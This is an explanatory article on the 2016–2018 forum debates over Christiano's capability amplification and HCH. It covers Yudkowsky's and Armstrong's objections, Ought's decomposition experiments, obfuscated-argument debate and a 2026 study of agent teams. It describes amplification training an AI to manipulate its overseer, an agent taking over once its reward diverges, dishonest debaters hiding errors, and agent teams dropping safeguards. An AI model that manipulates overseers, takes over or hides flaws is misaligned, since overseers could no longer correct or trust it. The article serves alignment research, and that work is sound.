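# Objections to capability amplification on forums and in comment threads, 2016–2018

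## What capability amplification is and where it was debated

Capability amplification is a method for turning a weak decision-maker into a stronger one, typically by having a person split a hard question among many copies of a weak AI and combine the answers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI for part of the period, proposed it in 2016 as part of a plan for building AI systems that outperform people and still try to do what people want. The plan, later called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), repeatedly alternates amplification with distillation, which means training a fast AI to imitate the slow combination of person and copies. Between 2016 and 2018 critics raised a long series of objections to the plan, mostly in blog comments and forum threads, and Christiano answered many of them there.

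Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) starts from the difficulty of stating what a very capable AI should do. An AI that merely imitates people will not improve on them, and one that does whatever looks good to people will inherit their misjudgements. A simple goal, such as keeping a bridge from falling down, leaves out most of what anyone cares about. Stating human goals completely would be a massive project, and consequences that take decades to arrive are useless as a training signal. Christiano therefore looked for an operation that improves a given policy, meaning any rule that maps inputs to outputs, and that could be applied repeatedly. This approach did not require him to define a good policy.

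### The loop

The scheme has two parties: H, the human overseer, and A[n], the AI trained in round n. One round goes like this.

1. H receives a question that A[n] cannot answer well alone.
2. H breaks it into smaller questions whose answers will combine into an answer to the first (decomposition) and puts each to a copy of A[n].
3. H combines the replies, using notes, programs or any other tool to hand. The result is slow and expensive, but better than what A[n] would have produced.
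4. A[n+1] learns, from many such examples, to give in one quick step the answer that H and the copies reached together.
5. A[n+1] takes over as H's assistant, and the next round begins.

Christiano's first example is the question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, which A[0] cannot answer. H asks one copy of A[0] how to measure a substance's solubility, and it replies that you measure how much of it dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. A second copy gives 360 grams per litre for salt, and a third gives 2 kilograms per litre for sugar. H divides the two figures and answers that sugar is about six times as soluble.

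Christiano's example stops there, but it extends easily to a second level. After training on many exchanges of this sort, A[1] can compare solubilities directly. H now gets a harder question, which is how to tell without tasting whether the white crystals in a jar are salt or sugar. H asks A[1] which of the two is more soluble, a question H had split in three a round earlier, and how much salt 100 millilitres of water will dissolve. A[1] replies "sugar, by about six times" and "36 grams". H can then answer that one should stir 100 grams of the crystals into 100 millilitres of water, because sugar will dissolve completely, while salt will leave a thick layer at the bottom. A[2] will learn to answer the jar question directly, and H can then use that question as one part of a larger one.

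In theory, the growth is fast. If H consults two copies of the AI in each round and the initial AI contributes nothing, then A[1] is equivalent to one person, A[2] to three people, A[3] to seven, and A[n] to 2ⁿ − 1. Twenty rounds give the equivalent of more than a million people working on one question, using only the compute needed to run a single trained model. This assumes perfect imitation at every step, which is one of the assumptions the critics did not accept.

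In 2016 Christiano had not yet settled on imitation. In the sequence he wrote out then, and reposted on LessWrong in 2019, H starts with a policy ∅ that does nothing. H amplifies it, uses the amplified system to define a reward function, trains a better agent on that reward, amplifies the new agent, and so on. In both this version and the imitation version, the amplified policy gets much more time to run. A policy A may run in one second, while the amplified policy, A⁺, may take up to a day. Christiano gave this as one of two reasons to think amplification is easier than the whole problem of building an AI that does the right thing. The other was that amplification starts from a policy only slightly weaker than the one wanted. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the second reason little credit in a comment on the repost. He argued that anyone who could amplify weak policies efficiently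 could start from a neural network with random weights and solve the full problem, so he found the time allowance the more interesting advantage.

Christiano also gave the limits of the procedure a precise form. Take a class 𝓐 of policies that people can run efficiently, for instance everything a ten-layer neural network can implement. Write A ⪰ B when people would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to arise. Then:

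- C is reachable from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if some intermediate B in 𝓐 is reachable from A and can itself reach C.
- An obstruction is a division of 𝓐 into two parts, 𝓛 and 𝓗, such that no policy in 𝓛 can be amplified into one at least as good as any policy in 𝓗.

Ideally every policy in 𝓐 would be reachable from ∅. Showing that amplification has a ceiling requires finding an obstruction, and Christiano gave a toy example. In it, his brain encodes a random function of bit strings, he can take in one bit per second, and asking him is the only way to evaluate the function. An amplification procedure that lasts N seconds can then never learn the function's value on strings longer than N bits. Christiano thought that whether real human knowledge contains anything comparable depends on what the information is about.

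### HCH, the limit of the loop

If the loop runs forever, it approaches HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which Christiano had described in January 2016. In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had the machine. So the person consults a copy of themselves, who consults another copy, without limit.

Amplifying ∅ gives a procedure, ∅⁺, that calls only on H. Amplifying again gives ∅⁺⁺, which calls on H and ∅⁺. Since ∅⁺ consists only of calls to H, so does ∅⁺⁺, and the same holds at every later stage. Under some mild assumptions, the sequence settles at a fixed point, Ω, which Christiano described as very similar to HCH. Nobody could ever compute Ω, because the number of calls grows exponentially, but it has a short description in terms of H.

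That makes HCH useful to both sides. Christiano considered it the best precise definition he had of a person's considered judgement, though he allowed that it had plenty of problems. A critic can use it as a shortcut, because no number of rounds will achieve what Ω cannot do. Christiano's own hard case was writing a textbook on general relativity. Suppose H is a person who has never learned calculus and works for one day. There may be no way to teach that person relativity in a day, so many copies of H would have to write the textbook without any of them understanding the theory, and every sentence would still have to be right. He conceded that this sounded hard. A more guarded person also makes the system safer but less capable, and Christiano was unsure whether a practical version of HCH could match the learning algorithm it was built on while still reflecting the person's judgement.

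### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

On 18 October 2017, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) announced DeepMind's new Go program, which learned the game without human examples. A day later, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano called the program a proof of concept for his own strategy.

AlphaGo Zero learns two functions of the board position. The first, p, predicts which move the program will eventually choose, and the second, v, predicts who will win. To pick a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses p and v to focus on the promising ones. Training then adjusts p to predict the chosen move without the search. A better p makes the next search stronger, which gives p better moves to learn from, and the cycle repeats. In Christiano's mapping, (p, v) corresponds to the weak AI, tree search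 to amplification, and the training of p to distillation.

The comparison is good evidence that this kind of loop can greatly improve a system that starts with almost no ability. It is much weaker evidence about alignment, and Christiano himself said that tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would not preserve it. A commenter explained that the search maximises a given measure of success, so if that measure is slightly wrong, maximising it hard enough leads to bad outcomes. Christiano placed his hope in a different improvement step, which gives a policy that already "wants" to be aligned more time to think.

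Another commenter thought the analogy was incomplete. A simulated game of Go has a winner even if both sides play at random, so the program keeps getting corrective feedback from the rules, whereas an AI consulted about an open question gets no such feedback. The respondent conceded that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. A participant in a later thread made a related point about AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of the program to other board games. The closest equivalent to H in AlphaZero is a fixed calculation of who has won, which uses the entire board, is never wrong, and takes no advice from the system being trained. The participant proposed removing those properties to see whether training became unstable, an experiment that would have needed few resources.

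### Why alignment has to survive every round

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano defined an AI as aligned with H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition covers motives, but not knowledge or skill. An assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned, even if H prefers oranges. An aligned AI may misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano granted that the definition was extremely imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and what a person "wants". Other writers used the term more broadly, to include working out which values are right, and some later disputes arose from that difference.

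An obvious alternative would be to build the capable system first and fix its motives at the end. The trouble is that reinforcement learners, which are systems trained to maximise a numerical reward, optimise whatever reward they get, and nobody knows how to write one that faithfully tracks what people care about. Nor could an unaided person check the finished product. By the time A[20] exists, the only overseer able to judge its work is H assisted by something like A[19]. If A[19] is trying to help, H can train its successor with sound advice. If it is not, the fault sits inside the overseer, and H has nothing stronger to catch it with. So the scheme needs alignment from the start and has to carry it through each round, which gives the argument for its safety the form of an induction:

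- A[0] is aligned, because it narrowly imitates H.
- If A[n] is aligned, then H working with many copies of A[n] is aligned too.
- If that combination is aligned, then A[n+1], trained to imitate it, is aligned.
- Therefore every A[n] is aligned, however capable it becomes.

Another premise is that at least some people could eventually solve anything that any intelligence could solve, given unlimited time, memory and assistants like themselves. Christiano hoped that all of this was true, and his confidence in the research varied. In October 2016 he thought capability amplification was less tractable than his other problems and better suited to philosophers than to machine-learning researchers. A year later, in the AlphaGo Zero post, he called designing alignment-preserving amplification "a tractable problem today". In another 2017 post, which a commenter quoted back to him, he gave the basic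 strategy a chance of perhaps as high as 50% of eventually working for one common type of state-of-the-art reinforcement learner.

### Where the debate ran

The discussion was spread across several sites. The oldest was the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (usually shortened to Agent Foundations Forum), run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment. MIRI opened the forum to the public on 18 March 2015. *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) lists an article by Christiano on stable self-improvement among the first posts. Christiano published his main proposals on a blog hosted by Medium, where the definition of HCH appeared on 29 January 2016 and "Capability amplification" on 2 October 2016. ALBA, an earlier design also based on repeated amplification, dates from 2016 too. At the time he called the amplifying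 step "bootstrapping" or "policy amplification", so the oldest criticisms use those terms.

Medium was poorly suited to long arguments, and one of Christiano's regular correspondents complained that it hid comments behind clicks and did not show discussions as a tree. Criticism appeared on the forums instead. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, which assesses the agenda in general and ALBA in particular, appeared on the Agent Foundations Forum. *ALBA: can you be "aligned" at increased "capacity"?* appeared both there and on LessWrong, a community site for discussing rationality and AI. A few exchanges took place on Arbital, a site for collaborative explanations, where Christiano recorded an objection to his own optimism about robustness from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder.

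LessWrong became the main venue after its relaunch. The rebuilt site, announced in *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017), opened on 20 September 2017 with the old posts imported. The busiest months followed in spring 2018. Yudkowsky wrote up his general critique on 16 March, and *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) prints it with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. The AI Alignment Forum, successor to the Agent Foundations Forum, appeared later that year. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry dates its beta to 10 July, and MIRI (2018) noted its full launch on 29 October. The new forum copied everything to LessWrong automatically and, over the following winter, republished Christiano's old blog posts one by one. A post from 2016 may therefore be dated 2018 or 2019 there, with comments from readers who first met the idea two years after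 it was written.

### The prize for a fatal flaw

In *Prize for probable problems* (early 2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach was "doomed". Entrants had to post a link in the comments by 20 April, and work published before the announcement was eligible. Christiano would pick between one and three favourites, without promising to defend how he chose. He warned that the contest was not meant to be fair, because he had never explained his ideas clearly enough to make them easy to attack. Since many people favoured this or a similar approach, he wanted to hear of any dealbreaker as early as possible.

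He opened with his own list of obstacles that might kill the approach:

- Some important parts of thinking may be too big for an AI to learn safely from a human and yet impossible to decompose safely. Security amplification, which means making it harder to find an input that causes bad behaviour, might fail for a related reason.
- Amplification may leave the fundamental problems that interest MIRI where they were, and work only once people understand effective thinking far more deeply.
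- Some errors, or some harmful optimisation, may grow with each amplification and resist control.
- Corrigibility, which in Christiano's broad use is a disposition to help users stay informed, stay in control and correct mistakes, may be incoherent, too hard to learn, or too fragile to survive amplification. It may also give less protection against prediction errors than he was counting on.
- It may be impossible to guarantee any safety property in the worst case, on every input an AI might meet.
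- Informed oversight, meaning that a stronger overseer gains enough insight into a weaker AI's reasoning to judge its actions, may be impossible even if amplification works well.

Christiano asked for arguments that would raise a problem, explore the plausible responses and show that natural attempts at a fix systematically fail. He knew that a list of possible problems would not settle much, since he could always hope to fix any one of them. He described the goal as "a universal quantifier over potential solutions". One reader asked how anyone could rule out every solution to a problem with no formal definition, since a proof against one formalisation would not apply to the others. Christiano agreed that a mathematical proof would probably not be convincing on its own, and said he had meant an informal conclusion that no solution would be found. He compared this to cryptography, where no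 literal proof covers every attack.

Christiano also gave examples of arguments that had already persuaded him. One was a post by Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, about repairs to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. Some of those repairs depend on an importance weight, and Taylor argued, without advanced technical tools, that if the weight is even slightly wrong, the repair fails completely. The argument made Christiano very sceptical of all repairs of this kind, which is the sort of result he was asking critics to produce.

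Three entries shared the money:

| Winner | Award | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai | $5,000 | A post and the surrounding discussion on how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces |
| Eric Langlois | $3,000 | An intuitive argument that security amplification is harder than it looks |
| William Saunders | $2,000 | A clear account of a design constraint that would make people less optimistic about the scheme |

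Christiano classed Saunders's entry as a clarification rather than a new observation. He wrote that the contest had helped clarify his own thinking, and did not announce that anyone had found a dealbreaker. He set the question, funded the prizes and judged the entries, so the awards show which arguments he found valuable. All three awarded entries concern the drawbacks of cutting tasks into pieces small enough to be safe.

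## Whether a system of aligned parts is aligned

Yudkowsky began his critique with the step of the induction from an aligned A[n] to an aligned team of H and many copies of A[n]. His premise, which he expected Christiano to accept, was that a system made entirely of well-meaning parts can still do harm. The scheme therefore needs a further assumption that is true and narrower than "the parts are aligned", and Yudkowsky did not know which one Christiano had in mind.

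### An argument from what the parts understand

Yudkowsky's reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion.

- An agent's alignment affects only what the agent understands. A kind courier who does not know that a letter contains a threat will deliver it.
- In a large system of short-lived agents, each working on a fragment, no agent understands what the whole system is doing.
- So the whole does not inherit the alignment of its parts, unless something else connects the two.

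Yudkowsky took the premise about fragments from Christiano. He had asked what the system would look like before training compressed it into a single AI, and Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody having any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Searle argued that because the man does not understand Chinese, the room does not either. Yudkowsky rejected that inference, because a whole can understand things that its parts do not. But if the room can understand Chinese when the man does not, it may also lack his good intentions. If the messages order food from a restaurant, the man's tastes will have no effect on what arrives.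 Someone who agrees with Searle can still accept this last point, since it requires only that the room writes competent Chinese and that the man cannot read it.

Giving the clerks some discretion would not help much. Yudkowsky imagined moral people operating the parts of a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. Even if they can write a different symbol from the one the rules call for whenever they see fit, they cannot steer the machine, because they do not know what it is computing or why.

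As a concrete case, Yudkowsky asked whether a system of clever agents who know only arithmetic could invent Hessian-free optimisation if each agent ran for at most one day in total, long enough to learn algebra. This technique trains neural networks using second derivatives, which describe how quickly a slope is changing, without writing out the enormous table of them (the Hessian). Yudkowsky admitted that the technique was already out of date, but he picked it because no everyday comparison explains it well. Acceleration gives a beginner some feel for second derivatives, but nothing similar would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design, let alone invent it.

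If the agents come to understand the mathematics, someone has to explain how they manage it in a day. If they do not, they are carrying out a cleverer program that none of them can understand, and the safety of the system depends on that program. Yudkowsky compared agents in this position to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. The case resembles Christiano's example of the relativity textbook, but Christiano had asked whether the book could be written correctly, while Yudkowsky asked who would control the writing.

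He conceded that the difficulty shrinks as the agents become more capable and live longer, and he believed that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos "could do nice things". But as he understood it, the proposal ruled out such agents. Training needs many examples, and nobody could collect enough if each took a person a month. He also understood the first agents to be less able than an average person, and he was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for a day would ever invent the wheel.

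### The Go player with no scoreboard

Yudkowsky's other example concerns the comparison with AlphaGo, which he thought was kept aligned by the exact measure of winning at the end of its tree search. He asked what would happen without that measure. In his example, a recurrent neural network, which can feed its own state back into itself for any number of steps, makes somewhat better Go moves the longer it runs. A naive amplifier trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps. It then starts the first network from that state, runs it for another 200 steps, and trains again on the result. Because the original network's moves were aimed at winning, the naive expectation is that its successors' moves will be too, and that they will get better and better.

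If the original network would stop improving after a certain number of steps, amplification cannot take it further. The set-up does not record who won each game, so the network can judge its progress only by its own evaluations. Yudkowsky saw this as a direct consequence of preserving alignment. A system that uses no outside measure cannot be misled by a flawed one, but it also cannot get further than its own judgement would eventually take it.

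Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he disagreed about how high that limit is for humans. He expected people, even those with only a short time each, to eventually converge on good enough answers, so the limit did not worry him.

### Christiano's reply about optimisation

Christiano argued that unalignment results from specific optimisation pressures, without defending the claim that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens", he wrote. Such pressures exist when something in the system searches for or selects whatever scores best on a measure that differs from what people want. He planned to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat.

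A critic therefore has to show that something is steering the system towards a bad result. That does not follow from Yudkowsky's premises, even if both are true and nobody inside the system is steering the whole towards a good result. A hundred clerks who each check one page of a contract do not understand the whole contract, but nothing in their arrangement would push their combined report towards deceiving the reader.

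Other arrangements do contain such a push, and some look harmless. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at the University of Oxford, described one in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018). H asks several copies of A[n] for a plan, gives each a different starting point, and stops the others as soon as one plan pleases him. Distillation then favours programs that produce acceptable answers as fast as possible. Armstrong expected that after a few more rounds the AI would be extremely good at manipulating H. No copy in the first round had to be malicious, because H creates the selection pressure himself by stopping at the first plan that pleases him.

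Christiano accepted that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimisation, and that amplification fails if they do. The premise about understanding therefore also matters because, if nobody understands the whole system, perhaps nobody will notice that it has become a search for plans that please H.

Christiano thought the underlying disagreement was about whether cognitive work can be decomposed. If people can reach something like Hessian-free optimisation through many small steps that each make sense to whoever takes them, the system never needs a powerful search whose workings nobody follows. If they cannot, the designers must either give up the capability or allow the kind of optimisation he wanted to exclude. He hoped to settle the question by finding simple, concrete tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results, and testing them. Hessian-free optimisation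 was unsuitable as a test because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

The dispute was still unsettled in August 2019, when the research group AI Impacts interviewed Paul Christiano. According to the summary of *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI's researchers thought his proposals merely obscured the core difficulty of alignment, he was not yet convinced there was a deep core difficulty, and many of their disagreements remained imprecise.

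### Armstrong's charge that "preserving alignment" is not a valid concept

Armstrong doubted that there was any alignment for amplification to preserve. He first argued this in 2017 in *ALBA*, a post about Christiano's design of the same name. In his scenario, a reward *r* matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people have thought of. A human trains a weak agent on a reward that approximates *r*. That agent, given more capacity, chooses the reward for the next agent, and so on. If the humans never test anything exotic, the best they can hope for is that the rewards converge to *r*. Eventually one agent is powerful enough to take over, and its overseer fully agrees that it should, because the two share an objective. The agent then pushes the world into circumstances where *r* may not match human happiness, and it continues to maximise *r*.

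The agents could be said to have become misaligned when the last one took over, or to have been misaligned from the start, since *r* was always wrong about unusual circumstances. No agent's goal ever changed. Armstrong concluded that the word "aligned" has no meaning separate from how much an agent can do.

In the thread under *ALBA*, a respondent who wrote of "my schemes", and so was evidently Christiano, proposed reading "aligned" as "trying its best to do what we want". On this reading, an agent that gives its successor a reward plainly at odds with human interests has already failed to be aligned, however well both behaved before. He meant the condition to hold for every input, including exotic ones. He accepted that an agent might not know how to tell its successor to leave people in meaningful control, or might generalise in an unintended way, but thought these were separate problems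 to consider one at a time. Another commenter pointed out that ALBA trains each agent to maximise only the next reward it receives. Such an agent cannot plan better than its reward function can evaluate plans, so it should be incompetent in the same unusual circumstances where Armstrong expected it to be dangerous.

One exchange concerned supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. The respondent said that a supervised learner basically tries to do what he wants on inputs like those it trained on, but may generalise catastrophically to others. Armstrong answered that this probably summarised his whole objection. He thought that an increase in power brings about a change in circumstances, so such a change could not be set aside as a separate engineering problem.

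In 2018, Armstrong made the point more precise in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, which treats alignment as conditional on an AI's tasks and options. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it cannot influence who sends or receives messages. Let T[n] be the tasks that A[n] attempts and P[n] the set of policies open to it. Suppose that A[n] is aligned when it performs T[n] with the options in P[n]. Armstrong agreed that some process could probably guarantee that A[n+1] is aligned under the same conditions. But A[n+1] will do more and have more options, so the scheme needs a much stronger guarantee that A[n+1] is also aligned when it performs T[n+1] with the options in P[n+1].

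Armstrong argued that small tasks make this harder, because whether an action is good often depends on facts far outside the task. An AI that drives someone to a meeting needs to know whether it may run over a pigeon on the way, and the answer is different if the bird is the last male passenger pigeon. An assistant must therefore either know the full context, which defeats the purpose of giving it a fragment, or receive instructions that cover every trade-off in advance, which he thought was as hard as building a fully friendly AI. This supports Yudkowsky's argument with an example of missing understanding in an ordinary errand, without advanced mathematics. Commenters answered that the assistants would not need complete values if they were corrigible and kept the user in control.

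After discussing the matter directly with Christiano, Armstrong reported in September 2018 a definition that Christiano had confirmed. An aligned agent takes no unaligned actions, and it also assesses more powerful agents in a way that preserves alignment, including their own tendency to preserve it. Armstrong accepted that alignment in this sense carries over correctly from one round to the next. His earlier charge that the concept is invalid does not apply to this definition. But he found it far less intuitive than "a nice agent can check that its successor is nice", and he suspected that any such definition would either be too narrow or already contain everything one needs to know about human values. A commenter largely agreed about systems that maximise some simple measure of value, but found it plausible that the induction would work for a system that knows it does not know how best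 to help and keeps asking people. The definition also requires someone to establish at the start that A[0] will judge stronger successors correctly, which is a demanding requirement for an imitation of one person.

### Ascription universality

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to state what must be true for amplification to work. He asked whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works even though people fundamentally cannot understand it. This generalises Yudkowsky's question about Hessian-free optimisation. Christiano believed that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has a property he called ascription universality, so this property is the closest thing to the narrower assumption Yudkowsky had asked for.

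Roughly, a question-answering system A has this property if it knows everything that any slightly simpler computation C knows. The definition has four parts.

1. To find out what A believes, ask it.
2. To find out what C believes, use any reasonable method of ascribing beliefs to it. One might infer from a chess program's moves that it believes a certain line of play wins for Black. Christiano did not look for a single correct method, and required A to do at least as well as C under all of them.
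3. Compare the two sets of beliefs from the standpoint of some judge. Write 𝔼 for the judge's expectations, 𝔼₁ for A's and 𝔼₂ for C's. Then 𝔼₁ dominates 𝔼₂ if 𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[X] | Φ] for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about 𝔼₁ and 𝔼₂. In words, a judge who learns that A estimates X at 10 and C estimates it at 20 will expect about 10.
4. No fixed system can dominate every computation, so let A's resources grow with C. A is universal if, with only slightly more resources than C, it dominates C, whatever C may be.

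Suppose C proposes a design for a computer with a hidden backdoor. If the backdoor would work, a universal A knows about it. Applied to amplification, this would answer the bureaucracy argument, because no single clerk would need to understand the whole as long as the system could report whatever any part of its computation had worked out.

Christiano's own hard cases show how much he was assuming. He considered programs that search for a rule that predicts past data well, then apply it to new questions. If the rule works by ordinary deduction, HCH can follow the steps. If it simulates a room atom by atom, HCH must also work out how the atoms correspond to the two people sitting there. A rule that looks like nothing people do is harder still. In his example, it fills in a large matrix under many constraints, maximises a property called the log determinant, and reads a forecast off one corner.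 The forecasts are good, and the rest of the matrix encodes accurate beliefs about the world, but HCH may have no comprehensible argument for why the method works. It would have to learn from the rule's success how to interpret the other entries and when to trust them. Christiano thought a sufficiently careful reasoner could do this, but he called the discussion speculative and remained most worried about opaque computations that "just work".

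The definition also conflicts with the precautions planned for amplification. A designer would show H only small inputs to protect him from harmful messages, but H would then lose any knowledge he can use only on large inputs. From the designer's better-informed standpoint, the system would no longer be universal. One can instead judge the system from a less informed standpoint, but a commenter asked why anyone should trust the result. The reply was that people should be fairly happy to learn that they would trust an AI if they knew little chemistry, even though the chemistry they do know might reveal a danger. The reply added that the definition would probably change anyway. Christiano had replaced a vague assumption with a much more definite one, but he had not shown that HCH satisfies it.

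### Work split among people who cannot see the whole

Ought, a research organisation that worked closely with Christiano's ideas, took on most of the experiments he had called for. Ought (2018) used the name factored cognition for the hypothesis it was exploring, that one can answer difficult questions by dividing the work among agents "who don't know the big picture". Yudkowsky's second premise concerns agents in the same position, and human volunteers can stand in for them.

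*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes the earliest substantial test, which ran with programmers from September to November 2018. Each player worked for ten minutes on a problem from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and then passed the code and notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for such problems. The 103 volunteers spent a combined 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

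Progress depended on whether a player could do a task without understanding the rest of the problem. One participant recalled that someone had noticed the need for a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes. On other problems, the same participant opened ten pages of notes and spent the entire turn reading. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a single wrong line of code that nobody had time to find. This looks like Yudkowsky's bureaucracy on a small scale, but it is weak evidence for his conclusion. The players were new to the method, only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, and Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison with people working alone. The players also passed work from one person to the next, whereas amplification divides it into a tree of separate questions.

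Ought (2020) tested trees of claims about film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. For each tree, an expert read a whole review and wrote a main claim about it that the expert could call true or false with at least 90% confidence. The expert supported this claim with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The experimenters accepted the main claim only if every step passed. They analysed 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments in all.

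| What judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim only | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Main claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Main claim, smaller claims and quotations, one step at a time | 91% | 42% | 69% |

The perfect score in the first row is based on only two accepted claims. The other rows show that people who never saw the whole could sometimes detect a false argument about it. But Ought chose the thresholds behind these figures after seeing the data, and the results depended heavily on them. Under a more ordinary rule, which required the 25th percentile of the judgments to exceed 50%, accuracy on the largest trees fell to 59%, and only 60% of the accepted claims were true. The results do not establish that larger trees did better than smaller ones.

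The mistakes reveal more about composition than the averages do. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which on their own support the claim well enough. Details scattered through the full review showed that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no short quotation would have corrected the impression. In another tree, the smaller claims were that a reviewer stressed a film's political statements and was excited that it was spreading despite a ban in China. Judges accepted the conclusion that he was glad its political message was spreading, when he was actually pleased by its artistic treatment of history. In eight of the nine false arguments that got through under the ordinary rule, judges had overlooked missing evidence. Armstrong's pigeon raises the same difficulty, because nobody's piece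 of the work contains the fact that matters.

These trees averaged about four steps and did not resemble a civilisation of assistants. Ought expected larger trees and better instructions to help. The experiments leave open whether decomposition can reach Hessian-free optimisation, but they show that people easily lose context when they divide a one-page film review.

### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

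Larger trees have another problem, which researchers found while studying debate, a relative of amplification in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They wrote in their summary that they had no fix for such "obfuscated arguments" and that the problem might seriously limit both debate and IDA.

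In the standard example, *x* is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that *x* is itself prime. The debater divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into intervals and claims that each contains no factor of *x*. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows *x* is not prime, so both know that at least one of these claims is false. To identify which, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for numbers this large. If the honest debater challenges one interval, the dishonest debater divides it again and makes the same claim about each part.

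In amplification, H could ask a copy of A[n] to search each interval for a factor, and every copy might honestly report that it had found none. No part of the system lies or does harmful optimisation, yet the combined answer is wrong. The comparison with debate is not exact, because H does not want to deceive himself, so a bad division would have to come from an accident or a faulty assistant. This is still a serious difficulty for a plan that relies on sound small steps to ensure a sound result.

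*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. One AI, the prover, divides the problem into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to assign each claim a probability, not find the error. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether that probability is too high or too low. Its reward grows with the size of the mistake it correctly identifies.

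Suppose one of *q* claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 1/*q* of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is wrong by only 1/*q*, and the prover gains almost nothing. If the prover obscures the next level in the same way, the error falls to about 1/*q*². Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every strategy a dishonest prover might use, some estimator can limit the prover's winnings with comparable computing effort. But the computation required grows exponentially with the number of claims at each step, so that number has to stay small.

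An honest prover can win too, but only with stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If two thirds of studies support a drug, overturning the conclusion that most do requires discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives ρ = 4. The argument from intervals fails if any one of its *q* claims is false, so its ρ is *q*. The method rejects arguments that are too fragile, even when they are correct.

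Even for stable arguments, the theorem guarantees an honest prover only a small average payoff, at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on a scale from −1 to 1, where *d* is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the guaranteed minimum is 1/4,096, which a training process would have to detect. Three co-authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper and corrected it with a new definition of stability. The result gives a precise condition, which Christiano lacked in 2018, under which dividing a problem is safe even when nobody can locate every error. It concerns whether the system gives correct answers and does not address what the AIs inside it are trying to do.

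### Teams of aligned language models

By 2026, researchers could test the composition claim directly on AI systems. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of agents on the same 12 tasks. The team's agents ran on the same model as the single agent but had different roles. Ten tasks were to write a business plan for a situation modelled on a case where a US agency had penalised a company, and the other two were to write software. The main comparison used Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, the AI company where most of the researchers worked. They measured how closely the results kept to the standards Anthropic had published for its models.

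The teams did better at business but followed the standards less closely. Single agents' business plans scored 2.92 points higher for adherence on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, but when Shen and colleagues excluded all refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which system had written each plan also preferred the single agents' plans on ethical grounds, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

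The transcripts fit Yudkowsky's premises closely. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while agents who only had to search the web or project revenues did so without considering them. Constraints that the manager left out of a subtask tended to be lost. One task was to write software that recommended the news articles that would attract the most views, using data in which false stories were more popular. Single agents usually added hard-coded safeguards against misinformation, but teams almost never did.

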